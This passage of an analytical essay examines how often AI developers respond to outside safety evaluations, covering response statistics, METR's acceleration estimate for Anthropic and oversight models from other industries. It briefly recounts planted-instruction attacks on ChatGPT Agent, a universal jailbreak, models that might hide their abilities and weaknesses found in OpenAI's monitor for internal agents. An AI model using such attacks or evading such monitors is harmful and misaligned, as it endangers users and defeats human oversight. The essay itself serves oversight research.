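| No specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0% of the 179) |

Each of the 211 findings had to rest on evidence from tests or observation and describe a possible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. These criteria make it harder for a company to dismiss the findings as irrelevant, but they probably also leave out problems the frameworks don't mention, such as bad legal advice.

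A company's action counts as a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. Suppose a university team publishes a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. If the developer retrains its filter but announces only "improved safeguards", the finding is recorded as unanswered. A finding that the company publicly rejects with good reasons is also recorded as unanswered, because a rebuttal isn't a mitigation. Deciding whether a response is proportionate takes judgement, since blocking the one prompt in the report might not be enough if the same trick works in a hundred other wordings.

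Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%. Only one case involved binding action. That is not very surprising, because American federal policy in this period relied mainly on voluntary commitments, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, the last month the study covers. Uptake also doesn't prove influence. For example, the US commerce secretary cited government tests of DeepSeek's models six months after parts of the Commerce Department had banned them.

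### Silence or inaction?

Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, had a qualifying public response. This share depends on two things: how often companies act on a finding, *h*, and how often they publicly credit the finding when they do act, *p*. The study observes only the product:

*h* × *p* = 0.14

If companies credit every finding they act on, they act on 14% of findings. If they credit half of the findings they act on, they act on 28%, and if they credit one in five, they act on 70%. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities. Its numbers do support its narrower claim that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently.

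*p* is probably well below 1, because describing a fix can help attackers find the flaw in other products, and a company may not want to advertise that its safeguards failed. Companies also handle some outside results entirely in private. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind collected the outside testers' analyses and raw data, and its own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote internal reports. A finding could change a release at that stage without anyone outside the company learning about it.

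The sample also has gaps. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute gives developers feedback as a partner. If that feedback leads a developer to fix a flaw before release, the flaw may never appear in a published report, so the study would miss some of the cases where evaluation worked best. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that some agreements have an exit clause, which lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place, so the study would also miss some of the worst cases. Companies also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

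Other errors could make the 14% too high. A company may credit an outside report for a change it was already planning, or announce a fix that doesn't work.

Researchers could narrow the present range for the overall rate of action, 14% to 100%, by asking the evaluators. Suppose they contacted the evaluators behind 50 of the 154 unanswered findings, chosen at random, and confirmed that the company had quietly fixed 20. That would suggest quiet fixes for about 40% of the 154, or 62 findings, and would raise the overall rate from 14% to about 48%. With a sample of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 58%.

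Evaluators don't always know how a developer responded to their report, so retesting would help too. Suppose a reported jailbreak worked 80% of the time on the old model and works 10% of the time on the new one. The developer may have acted on the report, or the new model may be harder to jailbreak in general. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators need to test similar jailbreaks that nobody reported. If the success rate of those fell only from 80% to 60%, general improvement explains about 20 points of the drop, and the other 50 are probably due to the report. If it also fell to 10%, the result is ambiguous, because a good report can prompt a broad fix.

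The best evidence would be the company's dated records of when it received a finding, who considered it and what they decided. An embedded evaluator or a regulator could check these records without publishing the details of the flaw.

### Cases where a company changed something

In July 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI reported that an attacker could combine them with planted instructions to take control of the machine the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

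Anthropic described a larger change that September. It had restructured part of its safeguards because testers from CAISI and its British counterpart had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different questions.

In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

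In all three cases, the testers found a concrete flaw in a safeguard, and the company could confirm it by repeating the attack. The company had invited the testers and wanted the safeguard to work, and no fix required it to give up a product. These conditions probably explain much of why the companies made the fixes, though three cases that companies chose to talk about aren't enough to establish this.

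Companies have a much harder time visibly acting on findings about their reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic had made in February that its models posed little risk from automating research. Part of that case was a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Anthropic can't fix this in a day, though it can write a better report. But its policy requires a new report every three to six months anyway, so a better one wouldn't show that Anthropic had improved it because of METR's criticism.

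A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would be the hardest test of whether results change decisions, because the proper response might cost the company a lot of money. None of these three cases comes close to that.

### METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold

Events in late 2026 involving a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy show how difficult it is to trace a company's decision to an outside evaluation. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

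| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report says AI is speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR staff work inside Anthropic |
| Late September | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate of about 2 times |
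| 9 November | Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic says that it has met the threshold |

Over 11 weeks, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

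The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

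These figures don't establish whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2, because the interval includes values above and below it. METR's comparison period may also differ from the one in Anthropic's policy, which refers to the fastest sustained progress before AI was much help. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, nevertheless concluded from the report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

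METR had more evidence than it could publish. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, since a rival could learn from such figures which research was working. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

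The August report shows how much a redaction can matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said it seemed plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

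METR's work could have prompted Anthropic's announcement, which came five days after METR published, but Anthropic gave a different reason. Its filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on observations of current models. METR's main measurement is retrospective, so it could have informed Anthropic's view of overall progress but not replaced its forecast of future models.

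Anthropic was also moving in this direction before METR published. Its private estimate was close to 2 in August. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had publicly estimated at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report and didn't find METR's result surprising. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), the filing of 2 November said that Anthropic had not found any current model to be over the threshold and was still assessing the data.

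However, that filing doesn't rule out METR's influence. METR's staff had been inside the company since August, and Anthropic had to read the assessment before publication to decide what to redact, so Anthropic's executives could have known METR's conclusions by 2 November. They may also have wanted to avoid contradicting, in what they told investors, the public statements of an evaluator with access to the private data. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a legal reason to disclose important risks with or without METR.

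Internal drafts could show whether METR's findings affected Anthropic's determination. METR probably made little difference if Anthropic's staff had written the determination in September and were waiting for approval, but a lot if they changed an earlier draft after reading its findings. It is also unclear how much the determination will change inside Anthropic. Its policy's safeguards for this level don't include stopping, though the November filing mentions possible policy changes to preserve human control over the development of new models.

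METR's influence on people outside Anthropic is easier to see. Mowshowitz reports that many people shortened their forecasts because of the assessment, and suggests that Congress ask for the full version.

### Who has to answer a finding in other industries

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that AI needs formal procedures for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Some American rules show how such procedures work outside AI.

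| Industry | Who must answer | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drugs | a company that gets a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration | usually 15 working days | the agency, often by inspecting again |
| Nuclear energy | a plant operator that gets a notice of violation | usually 30 days | inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Transport | the Secretary of Transportation, when the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the department | 90 days | the board, which publicly tracks the response |
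| Finance | an accounting firm whose quality controls its regulator has criticised | 12 months | the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board |

AI developers mostly have no duty to respond when an outside evaluator publishes a finding. They can reply, fix the problem without announcing it, or do nothing, and often nobody goes back to check.

The transport rule is probably the closest model for an organisation like METR. The safety board investigates accidents but can't order changes. The Secretary still has to say in writing whether the department will follow its recommendation, and explain any refusal. If AI companies had to respond to evaluators in the same way, a future version of Casper's study could count refusals separately from unannounced fixes. Companies would have to respond even if they disagreed with the evaluator about how dangerous a model is.

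Under the accounting rule, the oversight board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year, and can publish them if it doesn't. A similar rule could suit flaws in AI safeguards, because publishing them early might help attackers. A year would be far too long for a jailbreak, though, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

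A law on response times wouldn't give AI evaluators the legal backing these overseers have, or written requirements like those a nuclear inspector can check a plant against. An evaluator who reports that a model might hide its abilities may not even know how to tell whether the developer has fixed the problem.

Several proposals would bring parts of this system to AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends sending the full findings, including confidential material, to both the company and the body that oversees its auditors, so that this body also knows what the company needs to correct. The public would get a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favours publishing recommendations with the developer's responses.

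*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about setting up their own standards body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation, but it can fine American brokers or bar them from the business. An AI standards body without similar powers would have trouble making a member act on a finding when doing so is expensive.

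*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side because a company can carry on until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. A drug maker, by contrast, has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The criticism fits Casper and colleagues' account, in which even significant adverse findings seldom led to a public response. But evaluators can't yet prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so a strict version of the drug rule would stop companies from releasing new models until evaluators could. Requiring companies to respond to findings would be much less demanding, and governments could introduce that requirement before the tests improve.
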